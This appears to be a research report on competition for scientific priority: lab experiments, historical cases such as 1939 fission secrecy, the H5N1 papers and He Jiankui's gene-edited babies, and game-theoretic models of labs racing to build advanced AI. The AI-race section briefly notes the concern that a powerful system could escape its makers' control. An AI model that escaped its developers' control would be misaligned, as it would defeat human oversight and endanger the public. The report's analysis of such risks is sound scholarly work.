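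Tiokhin and Derex also had half of the students solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so that they could beat a rival without being careless by doing the sums faster. Competition did not make them noticeably faster at the sums. With competition, they again uncovered about three fewer tiles and were about 7 points less accurate. Earlier experiments have often found that competition makes people work harder, but Tiokhin and Derex suggest that guessing early may have been an easier way to win than doing arithmetic faster.

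If that is right, competition may improve effort mainly when people have no easier way to win. Unlike a runner, who has to complete the course to win, a scientist can often leave out part of the work.

The game differs greatly from laboratory research. The rival was a recording that could not respond, every grid had a known answer, and a mistake on one grid did no harm on the next. Scientists build on their own results, which gives them a reason to get each one right. But the students hurried even though the penalty for a wrong guess equaled the reward for a right one. Wrong results in science often go unnoticed for years, which makes scientists more tempted to hurry.

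Another experiment, *Decisions from experience competitive search and choice in kind and wicked environments*, found an even larger drop in searching. Its 277 participants could draw samples to learn about their options before choosing one. People searching alone drew 14 samples, while people under competition drew 4 and made worse choices overall. The study notes, however, that so little searching may be efficient for somebody who might otherwise lose the chance to choose.

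### When speed is worth it

Lower quality does not necessarily mean that scientists should have worked more slowly. Hill told Kellogg Insight that economists like competition because "it can encourage effort and timely disclosure", and other people can start using a rough result while someone works on a better one.

Hill and Stein describe a biologist who could produce a good protein structure in a year or a blurred one in six months. If she hurries, another scientist may spend a year producing the good one. Everyone gets a structure six months earlier, but the good one arrives in month 18 instead of month 12, and the two scientists together spend an extra six months on the work. This may be better if most people only need to know roughly how the protein works, and worse if they are waiting to design a drug.

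Whether racing makes research too hasty also depends on how much society loses by waiting. In the earlier example, a scientist with no rival works for 2.4 years because she loses little by waiting. Suppose the protein belongs to a virus that is causing an epidemic, and the value of the result to society falls by 50% a year instead of 10%. It would then be best for society if she stopped after about 1.1 years, at a quality of .67. Two teams that were certain they were racing and expected the runner-up to get 41% of the credit would stop at almost exactly that point.

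In an emergency, a race can push scientists to about the right speed. But they also hurry when nobody urgently needs the answer, because their pace depends on how many rivals they expect and how much credit they could lose. In the example, two teams racing to solve a protein from an extinct bird would also stop after 1.1 years.

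## Have scientists endangered others in order to be first?

A rushed protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time and money. Research can also injure people who have no part in it, and it is much harder to tell whether the priority rule makes scientists accept more risk of such injury. No archive records dangerous projects the way the Protein Data Bank records races. The evidence is a few well-documented cases in which letters, inquiries and interviews give some idea of what the scientists knew and why they went ahead.

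### Fission in 1939

In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, feared that each split might release more neutrons, which would split other atoms in a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share such results privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, rejected the idea with the word "Nuts!"

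The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the episode from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. In the letter, he wrote more tentatively that secrecy might become necessary and that he would send a cable if physicists agreed on any steps.

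Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was studying fission, and he did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The team believed it had many rivals, but only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed also overestimated their competition.

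The Columbia group had sent similar results to the *Physical Review*, but Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay printing after Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller outvoted him. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban to ask the French to delay as well. Under the proposal, authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the journals could certify who had been first but wait to print until it seemed safe. The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late. On 7 April they sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, above the true figure of about 2.5.

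Joliot and his colleagues later gave several reasons for publishing, two of which concerned priority. They thought others would eclipse them if they kept quiet, because they doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact proposed by two refugees. They also thought they might struggle to raise money for developing nuclear power if they weren't first. But Joliot disliked secrecy on principle too, and the team thought the important facts were already leaking out. An American news release had even wrongly described the team's finding as confirmation of an earlier American one. People looking back on such a decision have some reason to play down a wish for credit, so their mentioning it at all is some evidence that it influenced them.

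They also thought the danger was remote. Like Fermi, they expected a bomb to take many years, if anyone could build one, because the designs they had in mind needed tons of uranium. The people most at risk were those a German bomb might have killed, including the French.

OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, attributes the collapse of the secrecy plan to Joliot's refusal. Weart spreads the responsibility more widely, noting that several Columbia physicists opposed secrecy and that the group soon released its own papers. He also argues that the French estimate prompted official nuclear research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Germany never built a bomb, so the disaster Szilard feared did not happen.

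### How physicists held back in 1940

Physicists in the United States did keep results secret the following year. Szilard withheld his paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. Fermi objected angrily when Columbia also withheld his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made carbon suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and abandoned carbon. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

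In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee then decided which ones to withhold. Breit expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who kept quiet, because scientists who aren't yet established give up more by not publishing.

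Both men evidently thought that scientists would hold back results more readily if they lost less by doing so. Breit's plan worked, but the offer of credit can't explain all of its success, because Szilard's failed plan had also protected priority. By June 1940 German troops were defeating France. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed any such plan six months earlier.

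### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011 a US government advisory board reviewed two papers about H5N1, a bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made a form of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads among people. An accidental escape or deliberate release would have endangered anyone exposed to the virus.

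The board debated for more than five weeks, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, and recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but not the full methods. Its chair, Paul Keim, called the worst cases "just enormous" in the magazine's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. Fouchier's team disagreed with the recommendation but "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

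After reading revised versions, the board, the NSABB, changed its mind. In March 2012 it recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and, by 12 votes to 6, publishing Fouchier's after further review (NSABB, 2012). The government agreed in April (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*).

This dispute is poor evidence about whether competition for priority leads scientists to endanger others. The two teams had similar results and may well have been racing, but scientists would want to publish whether they sought credit or thought the methods would help others fight flu. The board's first proposal would also have left priority largely intact, because each team could still have published its conclusions. The board saw the papers only after the teams had made the viruses, so it could do nothing about any risk of an accident during the experiments.

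### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later.

The children bore most of the danger, because CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place and they could pass any changes on to their own descendants. They had little to gain, because drugs controlled their fathers' HIV and a routine procedure removed the virus from the sperm before fertilisation. According to the data He Jiankui presented, one twin did not have the edit in both copies of the gene and so would not be protected.

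He Jiankui knew the dangers of creating gene-edited people. Science's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019) describes a talk he gave in California in early 2017, in which he called it "extremely irresponsible" to create them before solving the safety problems. About five weeks later, he applied for ethical approval to create them himself. Several scientists he confided in objected. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello warned him that he was risking the child's health, and the paediatric oncologist Matthew Porteus spent more than half an hour telling him why the work was wrong. By then the trial was already under way.

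The evidence that He Jiankui wanted to be first is fairly strong. His application for ethical approval compared the project with in vitro fertilisation, which had won a Nobel Prize. In an Associated Press report carried by Taipei Times (2018), he said he felt a responsibility "not just to make a first, but also make it an example". Junjiu Huang had already reported using CRISPR on human embryos in 2015 (MIT Technology Review, *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first*, 2018), so the remaining first was the birth of a gene-edited baby. Getz, Dellaire and Baylis (2018), in *Jiankui He*, quote the CRISPR researcher Sam Sternberg, who had long suspected that someone would rush to claim this "prize".

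There is less evidence of an actual race. Science's account names no rival who was about to implant edited embryos. He Jiankui had also asked a consultant to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism". In 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), found that he and two colleagues had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain". State investigators had already used that phrase in a report that, as Science noted, came without documentation, so the verdict adds little independent evidence of his motive.

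He Jiankui later told the South China Morning Post that he had moved "too quickly" and that the children were living normal lives (*'Respect them,' says He Jiankui, creator of world's first gene-edited humans*). Scientists condemned him and his university called his work a serious breach of ethics, but nobody disputes that he was the first to create gene-edited humans. Before an interview with The Spectator Australia, he asked to be introduced as a "gene editing pioneer" (*'They don't want me to rise again'*, 2025).

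### Pausing together

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. They hoped to use the technique to make medicines such as insulin, but Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that they were also terrified of creating diseases by accident. In mid-1974 a group of American scientists called for a pause in some of this research. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under strict guidelines.

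When Paul Berg led the call for a pause in recombinant DNA research, nobody had yet been hurt and the danger was uncertain. The field had many competing laboratories, but a pause that everyone observes doesn't change who is ahead, so no laboratory had to watch a rival publish while it waited. Berg shared a Nobel Prize in 1980 for his research on nucleic acids, including recombinant DNA.

A more recent call for restraint concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that human and animal immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and argued that nobody should build them. Some of the group had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that research. Nobody was close to building a mirror bacterium, so they lost much less than a team with a finished result would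 have, and they got credit for the warning.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Rivals | Clarity of the danger | Credit for holding back | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939 | One close rival, though the French believed there were many | Disputed | Priority protected if everyone kept to the plan | Joliot's team published |
| Fission, 1940 | Several groups | Clearer once war had begun | Original date and public thanks | US physicists withheld papers |
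| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Many laboratories | Uncertain | No one could get ahead by waiting less | Scientists paused, then resumed under guidelines |
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | Two teams with similar results | Experts disagreed | Conclusions could still appear | Board reversed its advice and backed publication |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | No known rival at the same stage | Clear to He Jiankui himself | Little | He Jiankui went ahead |
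| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody close to success | Uncertain but possibly very great | Credit for the warning | Scientists called for nobody to build them |

The number of rivals does not predict who held back. Many laboratories were competing in recombinant DNA research and still held back, while He Jiankui went ahead without a known rival, even though the danger was clear. Scientists held back when they could do so without losing much credit, but the failure of Szilard's plan shows that they also had to trust one another to keep the agreement.

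These comparisons are only suggestive. Between 1939 and 1940, the war made the danger clearer, Breit offered public thanks, and journal editors began sending papers to a committee. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these changes.

The cases are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. A scientist who quietly abandons a dangerous project usually leaves no record. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that fission might produce a devastating explosion and at first vowed to tell nobody. Historians know this because he later talked about it. Nobody can count the scientists who kept such a vow, so the cases can't show how often scientists put priority ahead of safety.

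### The unilateralist's curse

Scientists can endanger others even if none of them wants credit. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who can each do something that affects everyone. Each person judges independently whether it would be good for everyone, and acts if they think so. Their judgements vary, and it takes only one person to act, so the most optimistic person decides for all of them.

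One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, *V* is the true value of the action and each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*, then the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is

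1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose the action's true value is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would then act 16% of the time, because an error above 1 would make the harmful action look good. The chance that somebody acts grows quickly with the number of people.

The wish for credit makes this worse. As a hypothetical extension, suppose each person also expects to gain 0.5 personally by acting. Each will then act even if they estimate its value to society to be as low as −0.5.

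| People able to act | Chance that somebody acts, no personal gain | Chance with a personal gain of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 29% | 52% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |

The last column probably overstates the effect in large groups, where each person has less chance of being first and so would expect less credit.

Bostrom and colleagues show that people could avoid the curse by being more cautious when others can also act. If actions are as likely to be good as bad, with values that follow the same bell curve, each person in a group of four should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 1. The group could also vote and accept the result. The bird flu board's 12 to 6 decision was such a vote, although the voters were advisers, not the researchers. Bostrom and colleagues also cite the recombinant DNA pause as an example of a group replacing individual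 decisions with a shared one.

Optimism and the wish for credit can be hard to tell apart. Joliot's team doubted that anyone would soon build a bomb, which fits the curse. But it also called Szilard's proposal reasonable and declined it partly because others might publish first, a reason the curse leaves out. He Jiankui said he had met the ethical criteria for such work, and may have believed it. Simple optimism is harder to reconcile with his own earlier warnings, or with the prosecutors' evidence that his team fabricated an ethics certificate.

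The remedy depends on why scientists go ahead. Sharing evidence and judgements may be enough to stop those who have only misjudged the danger, but those who also expect to lose credit by waiting may agree about the danger and still publish.

The obvious objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, and who would probably have lost a vote among colleagues with access to the papers. They write that it is unclear whether more conformity would have helped, and that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, overstates this as a concession that history doesn't support their case.

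They also suggest the curse may once have done some good by offsetting scholars' excessive deference to authority. They think it may be more dangerous in science now, because scientists admire independence and win honours and prizes for originality and being first.

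## What happens to caution when a race can end in catastrophe?

He Jiankui put children at risk but was in no danger himself. The makers of a sufficiently dangerous technology would suffer from a disaster along with everyone else, so they have a selfish reason to be careful. Most models of this incentive concern races to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers think a powerful system could escape its makers' control. In these models the shared danger restrains the racers somewhat, to a degree that depends largely on how much better it is to win than to lose.

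### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later ones build on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions do not affect this risk.

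In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. They call *e* the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the teams were racing for credit, *e* would be the priority premium as a share of the winner's reward.

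Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*es*/μ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. In the Nash equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

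*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety of .5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. A team with more rivals wins less often, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the fewest precautions.

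If every team knows the others' capabilities, the danger depends on the best team's lead over the second-best, Δ. When the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own below *s* − Δ. Its expected utility would then be slightly less than *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking is therefore better for the second team only if Δ is less than *es*. The leader can choose any *s* up to Δ/*e* without being overtaken, so a leader who is only just ahead takes almost no precautions.

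Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger. A larger μ does too, because skimping on safety then seldom changes who wins. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster in such a race is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that race, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

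Racing lowers the teams' average payoff. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, gives a team's average payoff as the average safety multiplied by 1/*n* + (1 − *e*)(*n* − 1)/*n*. With two teams and *e* = 1, each could expect .5 if both took complete precautions, but in the top left cell of the table each expects .25.

### Luck and information

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves. Their model leaves out luck, because the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which describes two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

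exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than the other's wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and 99% when *m* is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

They also found that states are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, except in very decisive races. Two states that learn they are far apart compete less, while two that learn they are close cut their precautions drastically. The drop in competition is the larger effect when luck plays a big part in the race.

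A state that knows too little may also race against a rival that doesn't exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. Joliot's team made a similar mistake in 1939, when it thought it had many competitors.

### Two labs, careful or hasty

An example invented for this report shows when labs in a race stay careful. Two labs each choose to be careful or hasty. If they choose the same, each wins half the time, but a hasty lab beats a careful one three times in four. A careful winner does no damage, but a hasty winner has a probability *q* of causing a disaster that costs each lab *D*. Let *G* be the gap between the winner's reward and the runner-up's.

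If the rival is careful, haste raises a lab's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4, an expected gain of *G*/4. It also creates a 3*q*/4 chance of disaster, an expected loss of 3*qD*/4. The lab therefore does better by being hasty if *G* is more than 3*qD*.

If the rival is hasty, haste raises a lab's chance of winning from 1/4 to 1/2, which is again worth *G*/4. It also raises the probability of disaster from 3*q*/4, the risk the rival creates even if the lab is careful, to *q*. This adds *qD*/4 to the expected loss, so haste is the better choice if *G* is more than *qD*.

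So a lab should always be hasty if *G* is above 3*qD* and always careful if *G* is below *qD*. Between those values, it does best to match its rival. The table shows each lab's expected payoff when *qD* is 2. The middle column uses the split of credit that structural biologists expected in Hill and Stein's survey, and the last column uses the measured split of citations.

| Choices | Rewards 10 and 0 | Rewards 7.1 and 2.9 | Rewards 5.6 and 4.4 |
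| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both careful | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Hasty lab facing a careful one | 6.00 | 4.55 | 3.80 |
| Careful lab facing a hasty one | 1.00 | 2.45 | 3.20 |
| Both hasty | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

If the winner takes everything, a lab does better by being hasty whatever its rival does. It gets 6 rather than 5 if the rival is careful, and 3 rather than 1 if the rival is hasty. Both labs are therefore hasty and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by being careful. This happens whenever *G* is more than 3*qD*. Two hasty labs still win half the time each, so neither gains any reward from its haste, and each bears an expected loss of *qD*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by making a choice that leaves both worse off.

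With the measured citation split, *G* is only 1.2 and both labs are careful. With the expected split, *G* is 4.2, and a lab should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 55% likely to be careful, and hasty otherwise.

Caution is harder to sustain with more labs. Suppose five labs compete, a hasty lab is three times as likely to win as any one careful rival, and every lab but the winner gets the smaller reward. Haste is then always the better choice if *G* is more than about 1.9*qD*, compared with 3*qD* for two labs. Under the expected split, two labs could trust each other to be careful, but five would all be hasty. Under the measured split, all five would still be careful, but only narrowly.

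### Why a shared disaster deters so little

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the prospect of a terrible disaster may not stop a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. According to the paper, a catastrophe that hits every player equally does not affect each player's decision about when to launch. If a rival is going to launch anyway, a player who waits suffers the same catastrophe and loses the prize too.

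The two-lab example shows the same thing if a lab can leave the race. Suppose the rewards are 3 and 0, the expected loss from disaster, *qD*, is 2, and the rival is hasty. If the lab drops out, the rival is certain to win and the lab expects −2. If it stays and is hasty, it expects 1.5 − 2, or −0.5. Both are losses, but staying is better by 1.5 however large the disaster is, because the lab expects to lose *qD* either way.

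Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The expected value to each firm of reaching AGI is positive up to a critical number of firms and negative beyond it, but the firms race anyway. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm firms whether or not they are in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

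The cancellation is complete only if a lab's own choice doesn't affect the chance of disaster. In the two-lab example, a careful lab facing a hasty one wins a quarter of the time and so prevents a quarter of the disasters, which is a good reason to be careful if *D* is large enough. A single careful lab with many hasty rivals prevents very few disasters, so it has less reason to be careful.

A disaster would deter haste more if it hurt only the lab that caused it. A lab facing a hasty rival should then be hasty only if *G* is more than 2*qD*, twice the threshold for a shared disaster. The lab is not harmed when its rival's haste goes wrong, so it has more to gain by being careful and losing the race.

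Some writers doubt that racing is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, because the risks are larger and the benefits of winning smaller than its advocates think, and that it makes an opponent more likely to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, also rejects the comparison. In the two-lab example, these objections amount to saying that *G* is smaller or *qD* larger than advocates of racing assume. If the difference is enough that each side does best to match the other, a side that expects its opponent to race will race too, but one that expects care has no reason to. Whether this is the case depends on how large the dangers and benefits really are, which the structure of the race can't settle.

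### Slowing down together

Each lab in the two-lab example chooses once, but real developers can speed up or slow down as they see what others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while knowledge of how to keep the technology safe advances at a fixed speed, *g*. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may happen that ends both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β.

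Take α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, and if both slow to the pace of safety knowledge, at 0.5. Slowing together therefore costs each of them 0.5. If the leading firm slows alone, its profit stops growing, because its rival keeps coming, so it gives up 1. Suppose the danger of disaster is the same whenever a firm is ahead of safety knowledge:

- Below a rate of 0.5, the firms race, and they can't keep to the safe pace.
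- Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 1, a leader would rather slow down for a while than race the whole time, even against a rival that never slows, so both firms racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

These ranges resemble the ones in the two-lab example, but speed makes both of Fudenberg and Koh's firms richer, so when the danger is low they would rather both race than both slow down. Their race may still be a disaster for the public, whose losses the firms don't count. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to slow down if they did count those losses.

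Their model also gives a reason to disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about information, which is more useful when rivals can respond to what they learn. If firms can hide their newest systems for a fixed time before releasing them, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, where rivals need to trust each other, the firms can keep to a slow pace only if this delay is short enough. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is.

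### How much faster might labs go?

Gan (2026) quantifies these forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The race runs from an AI that can automate software work on machine learning to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but also means more months with a dangerous system in use. A catastrophe at one lab destroys what all three have at stake. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

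| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

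Racing and a common rule lead to different results because labs compete for a prize and because each lab counts only a third of the danger its research adds. If labs counted all of that danger but still raced for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. If there were no prize but labs still counted only a third of the danger, it would be 12%.

These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. Gan also set the strength of the prize so that racing labs would choose to spend 50%. This guaranteed that the calculation would show some strong incentive, and in the model that incentive comes from the prize. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the prize explains less of the gap. The common rule is also extreme, since spending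 0.06% on capability would almost stop the research. The calculation also leaves out what customers would lose.

Economists disagree somewhat about whether a single lab can slow the others by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to safety can lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slow pace, its two rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Small acts of restraint may even lead rivals to speed up. With three labs, that happens if the prize is worth less than three times what each lab would have without it.

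### How people play

The models assume that racers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play such a race and found that they responded to their opponent's last move, as labs do in the middle range of the two-lab example. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, which fits the earlier argument that a team certain to be beaten has nothing to lose by gambling.

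States may behave differently when deciding whether to use a dangerous technology at all. In the model of competing states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using the technology, if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable.

Games like these also leave out the shared disaster. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game from Domingos and Han in which a safe move advances a player 1 step at a cost, and an unsafe move advances her 1.5 steps for free but adds to the risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and only the winner can suffer the setback. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, also puts the risk only on the player who takes it. A shared disaster deters haste less than a personal one, so self-interested people might take even more risks in a game with a shared disaster.

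### When the prize is prestige

The two-lab example assumes that a lab keeps its reward even after a disaster. Gan assumes that a disaster destroys the reward, as do Fudenberg and Koh. Suppose the winner takes 10 and the runner-up nothing, *q* is .2, and *D* is 10. If the disaster also destroys the reward, a hasty lab facing a careful one has an expected payoff of 4.5, compared with 5 if it is careful too. Haste is then no longer the better choice against a careful rival, though it still is against a hasty one.

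The prospect of a moderate disaster may deter a lab that wants to be known as first less than one that wants to make money. A company needs customers and permission to operate to keep making profits, and a government needs a country to govern to keep its power, but a disaster doesn't change who was first. Prestige only partly survives a disaster, though. He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, kept the priority but lost most of the esteem. This reasoning doesn't extend to a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to give the credit.

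The runner-up's share of prestige also differs from its share of profit. If credit in AI split 56 to 44, as citations do in structural biology, enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model would be about .21. With two teams, μ = 1 and every capability known, the chance of disaster would be 20%, against 67% at an enmity of 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. But citations to two nearly identical protein structures are a poor guide to who becomes famous for a powerful AI. Labs may also expect a more uneven split than they would get, as the structural biologists did.

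Sharing results would end a race for commercial advantage but not a race for prestige. Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings on capability. No lab can then get ahead commercially, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule, because a lab's findings are worth less to it once its rivals can use them. But scientists earn credit by publishing, so labs racing for prestige could publish everything immediately and still hurry to be first.

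The labs in these models bear only a small part of the harm, whatever the prize. Suppose the disaster in the two-lab example causes a loss of 1,000 to the public and 10 to each lab. Two hasty labs competing for a prize of 10 cause the public an expected loss of 200. If the winner takes everything, a lab would do better by being careful, whatever its rival did, only if each lab stood to lose more than 50, or 5% of the public's loss.

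A lab usually gets only part of the benefit of its technology, so it can be right for it to bear only part of the harm. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a single firm will release a risky AI at the right time if it bears the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If its customers gain 3 for every 1 it makes in profit, it should pay for a quarter of the damage. With two firms, this may not be enough. Both may release too early, because whoever releases first gets more of the market, or too late, because each waits for the other to find out whether the technology is safe. In this model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period. A firm whose product caused an irreversible catastrophe could never pay for a quarter of the damage, because it would owe far more than it owned.

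## Do AI researchers compete for credit, and how much does it move them?

A model of an AI race represents the prize as a number, and it hardly matters what that number stands for. Real AI researchers may want colleagues to recognise them as first, but they may also want money, want their country to stay ahead, or believe that the technology will be safest if their own laboratory leads. A series of public disputes since 2025, mostly about mathematics, gives some idea of how much being first matters to them.

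### Two days at the mathematics olympiad

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had entered officially and had the organisers certify its results. OpenAI tested its model on the problems itself, and its researcher Alexander Wei announced the result on Saturday 19 July, before Google had said anything.

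Harmonic, one of the AI companies taking part, said the organisers had asked the companies to wait until 28 July to announce their results. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that his company had not been in touch with the olympiad, except that he had told one organiser in advance, who asked only that OpenAI wait until the closing ceremony ended. According to the Ars Technica report *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, DeepMind then moved its announcement up to Monday 21 July, while Harmonic kept to the 28th.

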